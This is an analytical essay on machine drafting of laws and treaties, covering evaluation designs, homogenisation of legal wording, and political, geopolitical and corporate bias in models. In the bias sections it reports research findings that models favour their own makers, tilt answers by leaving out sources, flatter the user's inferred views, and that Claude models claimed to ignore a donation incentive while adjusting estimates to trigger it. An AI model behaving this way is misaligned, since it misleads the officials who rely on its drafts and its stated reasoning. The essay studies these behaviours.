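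Experienced drafters would then look for defects, and litigators would look for loopholes. The officials who wrote the instructions would say whether the text did what they meant, which comparisons with a published text can't measure. The judges should also guess which drafts came from a model, because the test isn't really blind if they can usually tell. The organisers should score each draft by its worst defect. They should also time how long a lawyer takes to repair each draft, which would finally test the complaint from the House of Representatives that AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write.

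If professionals left serious defects in 10% of drafts and models in 20%, a study would need about 200 drafts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A small island state with three drafters would struggle to produce that many, but the House lawyers prepare thousands of bills a year. They could run a model on a few hundred sets of instructions while doing their normal work, not look at its drafts until the bills were finished, and pay only for the judging.

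A treaty version would have to test whether a model can leave wording vague when it should. The instructions would describe two governments that disagree about a point and want an article both can sign. Two teams of diplomats, one for each side, would read the drafts separately and say whether they could accept the text and what they thought it meant. A draft would pass if both teams accepted it, knowing that the other side read it differently. A model that removed the ambiguity would fail, even if lawyers found its article clearer.

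## Does machine drafting make legal language more uniform?

When thousands of officials draft with the same few models, their texts may become more alike, an effect that researchers call homogenisation. Tests of single drafts can't show whether this happens. Drafters also copied from one another long before language models existed, so machine-assisted texts have to be compared with human drafting that already involved a lot of copying.

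### How much drafters already copied

A trade agreement that Canada and Peru signed in 2008 has annexes containing the "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at the same time, and someone evidently pasted text from that draft into the agreement with Peru.

In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) compared 211 two-party trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. For each one, they found the existing agreement with the most text in common, counting any run of five or more consecutive words as a match. The median agreement took 69% of its text from that source. Albania's 2003 agreements with Moldova and with Bosnia and Herzegovina were 99% the same. Requiring whole sentences to match lowered the overlap by only about 10%. The software couldn't handle the longest agreements, so the result may not hold for those.

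In the closest matches, a country was nearly always reusing one of its own agreements. According to the published article's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), copying is most common among governments with little capacity and among powerful states that want to spread their preferred rules. Low-capacity governments copy to save work rather than to spread rules, but the resulting texts look much the same.

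American state legislators copy too, often from model legislation, ready-made bills that interest groups offer to anyone willing to introduce them. Journalists found 10,000 such copies over eight years, of which 2,100 became law, according to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022). According to the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report*, the journalists' software scored each bill out of 100, based on the longest run of words it shared with a model bill and the number of shared runs of at least five and at least ten words. The journalists counted only bills that scored 80 or more and estimated that another 10,000 scored lower, so the total depends heavily on the cutoff.

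*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compared 500,000 state bills with each other. Bills whose sponsors had similar political views shared a good deal of text, which suggests that shared wording often reflects shared aims.

### Measuring similarity

One simple measure breaks each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and divides the number of sequences in both texts by the number of distinct sequences in either:

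similarity = shared sequences / all distinct sequences

Suppose two ordinances have 100 distinct sequences each and share 60. Together they have 140 distinct sequences (100 + 100 − 60), so their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. If they share 80, their similarity is 80/120, or 0.67.

Allee and Elsig instead reported the percentage of one treaty's text that also appears in another. A treaty with 100 sequences, all copied from a treaty with 400, would score 100% by their method and 0.25 by this one.

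Neither measure shows whether two laws do the same thing. Changing "may" to "must" in the middle of a clause with 100 sequences alters only five of them. The two versions still have a similarity of 95/105, or 0.90, although one permits what the other requires.

Most experiments on language models use the cosine similarity described earlier. It can recognise a paraphrase, but it has problems of its own.

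### What the experiments found

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). Each wrote short pieces in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The model's first suggestion for the festival was always Christmas.

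The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group's style had shifted, the team compared texts that one group wrote with suggestions against texts that the other group wrote without them. The Indian writers shifted towards the Americans' natural style more than the Americans shifted towards theirs, though both shifts were small.

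The email, a request for leave, is the closest of the four tasks to official writing. When people wrote it without suggestions, software could identify their country from the text 83% of the time. With suggestions, accuracy fell to 60%, barely better than the 55% it would have reached by guessing "India" every time. People have no need to mention local food in a request for leave, so the suggestions must have affected how they wrote as well as what they wrote about.

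Petitions are somewhat closer to law. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added an AI drafting tool, and users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to separate the tool's effect from other changes. Access raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles, where people had mostly written "stop" and "let". The petitions didn't attract more comments or signatures.

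The petitions also became 49% longer, which makes the 23% increase in similarity hard to interpret. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) compared the same 20,000 Reddit comments cut to their first 10 words and to their first 150. With one of the three systems they tested for turning text into numbers, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968, though only the length had changed. It rose even more with a second system and hardly at all with the third. Liu and Shu list the petition study among those exposed to this problem. This doesn't refute the study, because only the petition data can show how much of the increase comes from length.

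Help from a model does still seem to make texts more alike. Liu and Shu reanalysed a well-known experiment in which Doshi and Hauser gave some writers a story idea from a model, and found that the assisted stories were more alike under all three systems. The texts in Agarwal's experiment were of similar length, so length probably doesn't explain that result either.

Two studies suggest that homogenisation depends on how people use the model. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the model's first drafts of stories were 36% more alike on measures of wording, and 43% more alike on measures of meaning, than the versions people submitted after working on them. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), pieces of fiction had an average similarity of 0.682 when the model was given basic prompts, and 0.580 when it was given more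 complex ones that included one of 233 invented author biographies. An official who supplies detailed local instructions and rewrites the result should therefore get a more distinctive ordinance than one who types "write a data center ordinance" and accepts the first answer.

None of these experiments used legislation, regulations or treaties. The nearest evidence from legal text is Giampieri's finding, cited in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), that models write formulaic contracts, some with clauses that don't apply in the relevant legal system. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column on Canadian law, warns that judgments may become more alike if judges write them with AI, but it doesn't measure this effect.

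A bigger obstacle to applying the experiments to law is that their participants wrote from scratch, whereas many legal drafters start from somebody else's text. If two cities paste in the same zoning rule, their versions have a similarity of 1. If each city asks a model to reword the rule, the similarity falls. Models could therefore make the wording of ordinances less alike than copying did, while making the borrowing harder to trace.

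### Why a shared model needn't erase all variety

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, give a mathematical account of what repeated use of one model would do. In a simple version, each writer settles on a weighted mix of their own preferred style and the model's:

settled style = (1 − w) × own style + w × model's style

Here w is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Suppose one drafting office writes "must" for 20% of legal duties and another for 80%, with "shall" for the rest, and the model writes "must" for 90%. If w is 0.5, the offices end up at 55% and 85%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30, and it disappears only if both adopt the model's style completely. If the developer then retrains the model on the offices' texts, the model's style will shift and both offices will shift with it, but the gap will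 stay at 30 points if w is the same for both.

Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is good for the group, because each writer benefits from clear, familiar prose while everyone shares the loss of variety. This result comes from theory and simulations, not evidence from real offices, and it concerns style. Few citizens would mind if drafters stopped varying between "shall" and "must", but similar convergence in penalties, exemptions and powers would matter much more.

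### Whose law the drafts resemble

If models make laws more uniform, they will probably move them towards the legal systems that appear most often in their training data. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short legal and administrative topics, such as "legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers in English assumed American rules and 53.3% of the answers in Chinese assumed China's. Without that instruction, the models more often compared countries or stayed general. In a separate test, *Location Not Found* (2026), the American default was strongest for questions about language and about the state, including its government, and much weaker for sport and leisure.

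English is a language of legislation in dozens of countries, so a drafter in Kenya or Fiji who forgets to name the country may get an American scheme. Naming the country is easy and seems to help a great deal. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested models on Chinese, Californian and German law, with questions such as whether a 16-year-old who buys an online membership is bound by the purchase. When the question named the place, GPT-5.6 chose the right answer 99.6% of the time.

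Adapting a foreign law requires keeping two legal systems apart, and the models had mixed results at this. When they had to match several conclusions to the three places, GPT-5.6 got all three right in 43.7% of cases, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6's score may overstate how much it confused the places' laws. It got each place right about half the time and usually got either all three right or most of them wrong, which could reflect trouble with the format of the task. It also chose the correct set of three answers 98% of the time when given ready-made sets. Still, Kingsland's borrowed reference to a heavy industrial district shows how a foreign term can survive adaptation.

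### What uniform wording is good for

Uniform wording has advantages. When 30 states use the same clause, a court's ruling in one helps lawyers in the other 29. Translators can reuse an agreed equivalent, and a company that operates in all of them can train its staff on one rule. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* notes that many states have nearly identical seat belt laws, and few people would want each state to write its own for the sake of variety. The Center for Public Integrity reported that legislators who introduced copied bills often defended them by citing uniformity.

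But most of these advantages depend on identical wording, and a language model typically produces near-matches. It may write "reasonable steps" for one state and "reasonable measures" for the next. Lawyers can then argue that the second legislature meant something different, because courts often assume that legislators choose their words on purpose. States that want uniform laws would do better to copy a published model law exactly than to consult a chatbot separately.

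### One error in a hundred cities

Uniform wording also changes how errors spread. Suppose a clause has a 2% chance of a defect that makes it unenforceable. If 100 cities draft independently, they can expect two defective laws. If all 100 use one clause, they can also expect two:

independent drafting: 100 × 0.02 = 2

shared clause: 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0 = 2

The averages are the same, but the risks are very different. If the cities draft independently, there is about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) that at least one law is defective, but practically no chance that all of them are. If they share a clause, there is a 98% chance that no law is defective and a 2% chance that all 100 are.

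The two arrangements would be equally good if every defective law did the same amount of harm, but a state can usually cope with two unenforceable water safety ordinances, while 100 at once could leave it with no working rules for months. Shared clauses also give companies more reason to pay lawyers to look for loopholes, because a company that finds one can use it in 100 cities.

On the other hand, cities that share a clause can share the cost of checking it. If a good lawyer's review cuts the chance of a defect from 2% to 0.5%, the expected number of defective laws among 100 cities falls from two to 0.5. If a defect is found later, one correction will work for all of them. Cities get these benefits only if they know that they share the clause, as they do when they adopt a published model law. A hundred officials who each asked the same chatbot don't know that their clauses match, so when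 a court strikes down one of their ordinances, nobody will think to warn the other 99.

Real cases will fall between the two extremes. A model varies its wording from one request to the next, but an error about what state law requires could appear in every version. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people who rely on the same system can make correlated errors. No one seems to have measured the strength of this correlation in legal drafts, although it would be fairly easy to ask a model for the same ordinance 100 times and count how often each defect recurs.

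### The study that would settle it

City ordinances would be better to study than treaties, because there are far more of them and trade agreements were already so alike that they could hardly become more so. Researchers could collect ordinances on a few common subjects, such as short-term rentals and data centers, from several hundred cities.

The collection of ordinances should start around 2010. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that scientific writing by authors with different native languages was becoming more alike before language models arrived, with the largest shift when neural machine translation spread. If ordinances were already changing in a similar way, comparing only 2021 with 2026 would lead researchers to attribute an older trend to chatbots.

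The researchers would then remove every passage they could trace to an earlier law or a model bill, and measure the similarity of the remaining text. They should compare only ordinances on the same subject and of similar length. As a simple check, Liu and Shu also recommend replacing each text with a random one of the same length and running the analysis again. If the apparent convergence remains, it was produced by text length.

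To show that models caused any change, the study needs a staggered rollout similar to Change.org's delay in Australia. An association of cities could offer its members a drafting tool in random order over two years, so that researchers can compare cities that have it with similar cities that don't yet. Officials without the tool may use ChatGPT anyway, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. The researchers should also have the tool write its own ordinances on each subject. If the tool is responsible, the laws of cities that have it should become more similar to those drafts, as well as to each other.

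Finally, people would have to read a sample of the ordinances and record their fees, thresholds, penalties and exemptions. If the wording converged but these didn't, the change would be only stylistic. If the fees and penalties also converged towards those in the tool's own drafts, the tool would have been setting policy for cities that had used it only for help with the writing.

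## Do a model's dispositions change the substance?

Steering is a change in a text's substance that comes from the model's dispositions rather than the drafting instructions. It is a separate problem from loss of variety, because a model can steer one city's ordinance even if no other city uses the same model.

### Four sources of tilt

Suppose a health ministry asks a model for a clause on how much notice a hospital union must give before a strike. The instructions don't give a number. The draft says 28 days, which gives employers plenty of time to arrange cover and takes much of the force out of a strike. At least four things could have produced that number:

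- Learned defaults. Long notice periods were common in the texts the model trained on, or human raters preferred answers of that kind.
- Agreement with the user. The official's request called strikes "reckless", and the model went along with it.
- Slanted source material. The official attached three documents, all from the hospital employers' association, or the system's search found only those.
- Deliberate shaping. The developer, or a state with power over the developer, trained or instructed the model to favour employers.

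Learned defaults and deliberate shaping are steering in the strict sense, because the bias is in the model, whoever uses it. When a model agrees with the user, the bias was already in the request, and a human drafter given the same slanted documents might have made the same mistake as a model that relied on them. The ministry needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. It can reword a slanted request or add the union's documents to a one-sided file, but neither will do much about a bias built into the model.

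The causes overlap in practice. Slanted training material becomes a learned default, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer wanted that default or never noticed it. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, points out that people can also publish material to influence how models answer unsettled legal questions.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The best-known experiment on this subject used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. About half of the assisted writers had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and the other half had one instructed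 to argue that it is bad.

Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5% exactly as the model suggested them. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes.

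The assistant also seems to have changed some people's minds. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the suggestions called them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

The researchers deliberately made the assistant strongly one-sided, so the experiment shows how much a model could steer people if it were designed to, not how much ordinary models do. The participants were paid volunteers who did not answer to a minister and probably had no great interest in the result.

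*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, that support the main finding. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Both the writing and the writers' attitudes moved towards the model's position, and most participants again didn't realise it. Neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes, Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. A ministry therefore shouldn't expect much from just reminding its staff that AI can be biased.

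*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Writers using an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memories for ideas and began to evaluate and elaborate on the ones it presented. An official drafting the strike clause alone might start by asking how much notice a hospital needs to move its patients, whereas one who is given a draft asks whether its 28 days' notice is acceptable and often decides that it is.

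### Political lean

The researchers in these experiments supplied the bias. Other studies have measured the political lean that models already have, and most find it somewhat left of centre. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used extended role play, seven of eight models leaned moderately left, and the eighth, Grok, had no statistically significant lean. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments models include, develop and put first. GPT-4o opened with a libertarian argument in 68% of its responses on social questions and with a left-wing one in 61% on economic questions. The figures for Grok 4 were 58% and 52%. The opening argument could matter in the preamble to a regulation, where an agency gives its reasons.

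Part of the models' political lean is agreement with the user, or with whoever the model assumes the user is. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models American survey questions and varied only what the questioner said about themselves.

| Questioner | Share of partisan questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
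|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% |
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer a questioner wanted to hear, without describing the questioner, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Their default answers therefore partly reflect a guess about the audience. An official who mentions working for a conservative minister may get quite a different draft from one who doesn't. The minister may want that difference, but it is a problem if the estimate of the bill's cost also changes.

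A model's political lean on questionnaires may not carry over to concrete laws. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with those of left-wing parties. When flagship models voted on 48 real federal referendums using the government's summaries, the majority agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 40, whether the proposed change was progressive or conservative.

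The results of some of these referendums may have been in the models' training data, since the votes took place between March 2021 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result 97.9% of the time, a suspiciously high rate. If the centre parties were usually on the winning side, a model that reproduced results from its training data would look centrist. The reluctance of Grok and Mistral is harder to explain by training data. A model with the same reluctance might draft narrow powers and long transition periods for any government, left or right.

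The closest study to real drafting comes from Sweden. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 policy proposals with 77 kinds of writing request, such as an essay or a blog post, and collected 148,302 responses from six models. No model clearly preferred one party. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The direction of the bias depended on the issue and the task. Grok differed most from the others on subjects such as migration, crime and gender.

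A ministry therefore can't learn much from a single score that places a model on the left or the right. A migration ministry, for example, needs to know how the model writes about migration. Even the Swedish study didn't ask models to draft a clause of a bill, and Lucau and Voicu complain that research on political bias relies on tests designed for people rather than on the work practitioners do.

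### International disputes

A model's attitude to particular countries is likely to matter more to diplomats than its position on taxes. This attitude varies with the model's maker and with the language in which the question is asked.

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models from South Korea, China and Japan on four disputes, including the one over the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. The Korean model's answers favored Korea in all four, even when the questions weren't in Korean. The Chinese model's answers generally favored China, but less consistently, and the Japanese model's showed no clear bias. A model's country of origin is therefore a reason to test it for bias, but doesn't predict the result.

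Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the stage of training at which such biases arise. In one of their scenarios, a country's military aircraft enters another's airspace and the other country shoots it down. The researchers ask the model which country acted more justifiably, then swap the countries' names and ask again. They tested seven small open-weight models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. Six of the seven were close to neutral on China beforehand. Afterwards, six had shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's country or region. In the most extreme case, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the odds of siding with China went from about even to roughly 18 to 1.

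Luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to one about one time in eight, though a test that also counts the size of the shifts makes luck a less likely explanation. No other model ended up strongly pro-China. The result suggests that much of the tilt appears at a stage where companies choose the examples and the raters, so they could probably reduce it. It doesn't show that they introduced the tilt on purpose.

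The effect of language is clearest in a study of the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate 20 statements, half favouring Russia's case and half Ukraine's, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average rating was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but tended to do so less strongly in the languages of countries that had given Ukraine less support in UN votes. Two delegations that ask the same model about the same draft article in different languages could therefore get different advice.

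One likely reason is the text available in each language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. They also found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That comparison is only a correlation, but it is part of six studies from which they conclude that state control of the media already affects models through their training data. A government could therefore influence a foreign company's model without contacting the company.

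Some states may shape models more directly. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models 145 political questions and found that Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors than foreign ones. The differences were smaller on less sensitive subjects, as one would expect from censorship, but Pan and Xu caution that they can't prove regulation caused them.

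Firmer evidence of deliberate shaping comes from xAI. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that the company's head of engineering acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions to block sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A ministry using Grok at the time to research a law on misinformation would have had no obvious way of knowing what was missing.

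Telling a model to be neutral may not help much. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that simple prompts of this kind had only a limited effect when models were asked about disputed historical events.

### What a reviewer doesn't see

A lawyer reviewing the strike clause sees that it requires 28 days' notice. The clause is clear and lawful, and some country probably has one like it. The lawyer doesn't see the versions with seven or 14 days, or the exception for urgent safety disputes that another draft would have included. Review is good at finding faults in the wording, but a clause may favor one side without having any.

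In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) show how a model can tilt an answer by leaving things out. Their imaginary user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. The researchers changed only the names of the companies. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful, which is usually a reason to accept the offer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

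Someone who read only one answer would see a respectable list of papers. The preamble to a regulation also cites a selection from a large body of research, and an agency's lawyers are more likely to check that the cited studies exist than to look for missing ones.

Models also make choices without mentioning that there was a choice. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "neighbour", "enemy", "aggressor" or "coloniser". The models often picked a language without asking, and their behaviour changed depending on which of these words was used. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked which language the user meant more often than the others. The study was exploratory, and the language a model picks for a recipe is little evidence of its politics, but the models often settled an ambiguity that a human translator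 would almost certainly have raised with the client.

Reading the model's own reasoning isn't a reliable check either. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all the world's giraffes, and told them that an estimate above a certain figure (or below it, in other runs) would trigger a donation to a good cause. Claude models often stated that they were ignoring the donation, then revised their estimates until they were high or low enough to trigger it.

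### The paired test

Researchers can detect this kind of bias by changing one detail that shouldn't matter and comparing many outputs. The same method would work for drafting, although nobody seems to have published such a test on treaty articles.

Suppose a model is asked to draft an agreement that lets one state's boats fish in another's waters. The brief doesn't specify the fee, who pays the inspectors or whose courts hear disputes. The model writes 200 drafts in which Chile owns the waters and Japan the boats, and 200 with the countries swapped. Judges read the drafts with the names removed and say whether the owner of the waters or of the boats got the better deal. Researchers then restore the names and count how often each country came out ahead.

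Swapping the names cancels any general preference for one role. If 70% of drafts favour the owner of the waters, whichever country that is, then 140 of the first 200 drafts and 60 of the second 200 favour Chile, which is half of the 400.

Now suppose that Japan comes out ahead in 220 of the 400 drafts, or 55%. The standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move the result of a fair model away from 50%:

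standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The result is two standard errors from 50%. A fair model would land at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in 20. That is enough to justify a larger test. With 1,600 drafts, the standard error would fall to 1.25 points, and if Japan still won 55% of them, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

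A single draft is almost no evidence of whether a model favours one side. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be fair, favouring Japan in 50% of drafts, or tilted, favouring Japan in 55%. After seeing one draft that favours Japan, the reader should raise the probability of a tilt from 50% to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.50), or 52%. A delegation that asks for only one draft of each agreement could use a tilted model for years without finding out, even if it reads every draft carefully.

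A model can infer relevant facts from a country's name, and it might reasonably write different inspection rules for a country with a much larger fleet, so the brief has to state those facts. Swapping names can't reveal a bias that affects both countries equally. To find out whether the 28 days in the strike clause came from the model or the official, the ministry would have to vary the request so that it sometimes comes from someone who sympathises with the union.

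### Drafting rules for AI companies

A government that uses a commercial model to draft rules on AI is using a product of one of the companies it wants to regulate. This is a conflict of interest even if the model is perfectly fair, just as it would be if the company had lent the ministry a lawyer. The rules have to specify which systems count as high-risk, whether a company must report an accident within three days or 30, and who pays for audits. Each choice could be worth a great deal to the model's maker.

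Models from some companies seem to go easier on their makers. Finke and Casper had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then scored how favourable the answers were, on a scale from 0 for equal treatment to 1 for complete favouritism. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic 0.05 and OpenAI 0.04. The study found no such bias in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. At the other four companies, the newest models were the least biased.

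Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies intended this, caused it by accident or had no part in it. A company might, for example, train a model on its employees' writing, which probably speaks well of the company.

Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards their maker, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to Claude.

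Nobody appears to have tested whether a model biases the text of rules that would bind its own developer. The nearest evidence comes from two of Finke and Casper's 25 prompts, which asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more and what policies might help. They combined the answers with those to the other 23 prompts, on matters such as whether to boycott the company, so they report no separate result for regulation.

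Swapping company names would not be enough for a proper test, because rules on AI normally apply to the whole industry and a model could be equally lenient to Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisers could have the model draft a rule requiring AI companies to report accidents and the same rule for chemical plants, with the same facts about the harm, and compare the deadlines and fines. They should also compare drafts by models from different companies. They shouldn't assume that a self-serving draft will be lenient, because a large company may welcome an expensive licence that its smaller rivals can't afford.

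### Human drafters tilt texts too

None of these studies compared a model's bias with that of the people who would otherwise write the law, so they can't show that switching to a model makes laws more biased. Ministers' staff have opinions, government lawyers have favourite precedents, and lobbyists are expected to favour their clients in well over 55% of drafts. A model's bias is also easier to test than a person's, because a model can write the same agreement 400 times.

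However, one model can serve many governments, while a human drafter usually works for one. Suppose drafters in 100 countries each choose a notice period for strikes, and their personal leanings typically lengthen or shorten it by about five days, independently of each other. These leanings mostly cancel out across the 100 laws, and the average notice period is off by only about half a day (5/√100). If all 100 countries use a model that adds five days, the average is off by five days.

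Using several companies' models would help less than one might hope, because the models often give similar answers. On Barmettler's questionnaire, leading models from 19 families agreed 92.3% of the time on average, compared with 88.6% for Swiss politicians of the same party. The models differ more on international disputes, at least when their makers come from rival countries.

In a negotiation, each side's lawyers normally favor their own client and look for terms the other side has added to its own advantage. If Chile asks a model to check a draft that Japan produced with the same model, the disposition that biased the text may also lead the model to judge the draft fair.

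The developer can also change the model for everyone at once. A lobbyist has to persuade each legislature separately, and usually leaves opponents in each who remember the argument. A model update could change the default notice period in dozens of countries overnight, and the developer might not know. But governments could share the work of detecting such changes, because a tilt that one of them finds in a paired test will probably affect all the others using the same version.

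## Who is the author in law, and what should be disclosed

Suppose the health ministry's bill becomes law with its 28 days' notice for hospital strikes, and a reporter later learns that a model generated the number. A union that strikes after giving only ten days' notice will still lose in court, because judges check whether parliament passed the bill properly and don't normally ask who drafted a clause. But they may have to interpret the clause, which is harder when nobody had a particular meaning in mind. Legislators might also have wanted to know where the number came from before they voted.

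### Why adoption is usually enough

On the simplest view, a text becomes law because a body with the power to make law adopts it, so a clause written by a lobbyist is as binding as one written by a parliamentary drafter.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) extends this view to language models. It draws on the Swedish legal philosopher Karl Olivecrona, who described laws as "independent imperatives". A sergeant's order works because a particular person gives it to somebody used to obeying, but a statute has no such speaker. People treat a statute as binding because officials followed a certain procedure and labelled the result "law", and it remains binding after everyone who voted for it has died.

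Rabanos and Spaić end with a thought experiment in which a tribe without formal rules finds a book of them and decides at a meeting to live by it. The chief settles disputes with the book and children learn from it. Somebody then discovers that the book came from a field where a thousand cats step on typewriters and a person copies out and binds whatever looks sensible. The discoverer tells the tribe that it has no law, which Rabanos and Spaić think is a mistake.

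The example is persuasive, but largely because of the meeting. The members had read the book and chose to be bound by it, which amounts to adopting it. Rabanos and Spaić go further and conclude that even rules from a machine that nobody prompted could count as law, provided people use them as law. That may be right, since customs have become law in roughly this way. But they address only what can count as law and leave open whether anyone should accept such rules.

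### Objections from intention

Many legal philosophers think that lawmaking requires an intention. According to Joseph Raz, an authority makes law only through an act that expresses its intention to make that law. Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash argue that a text has no meaning unless an author meant something by it. Rabanos and Spaić hold that language models have no intentions, so on Alexander and Prakash's view, a judge would have nothing to interpret in a clause that a model wrote.

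One account distinguishes three intentions that people tend to confuse. A lawmaker can intend to make a law of some kind, to make a text with particular content, and to change how people behave. When Ramiro Rosário typed his 49-word request to ChatGPT about water meters in Porto Alegre, he intended to make a law and to change behavior. On this account, he did not intend the text's particular content, because ChatGPT chose the sentences.

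This seems too strict once somebody has read and approved the text. People who sign a contract that their lawyer wrote normally mean to be bound by its words. Raz's account, as Rabanos and Spaić describe it, requires only that the authority intend this particular text to count as law. A councillor who votes for an ordinance intends that, so Raz could accept an ordinance written by a machine.

Words that nobody noticed are a harder case. Francesca Poggi, another legal philosopher whom they discuss, argues that a legislature can share an intention to approve a text without sharing any intention about which rule the text expresses. Members vote for a bill for different reasons, and the law attributes the result to the whole chamber, including those who voted against it. Few of Porto Alegre's 35 councillors can have had a view about each phrase in the water meter ordinance, and the same would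 have been true if Rosário had written it himself.

When people draft a law, however, at least one of them has usually chosen the word for a reason. Suppose a British bill gives a right to "employees" in clause 3 and to "workers" in clause 7. In British employment law "workers" is the wider group, so a court will assume that Parliament wanted clause 7 to cover more people. A careful drafter would have meant that, but a model may have varied the word for no legal reason, and the court would then enforce a distinction that nobody intended. Judges can't relax the assumption for machine-written clauses unless they know which clauses those are.

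### Knowledge and judgment

A text can be valid law even if the people who passed it did their job badly. Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, divides that job into two parts, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). One is acquiring, organising and comparing knowledge. The other is legislative judgment, which means setting the future direction of the law, balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Zamboni thinks AI can help a great deal with knowledge, but that judgment should stay with the institutions that have legislative authority.

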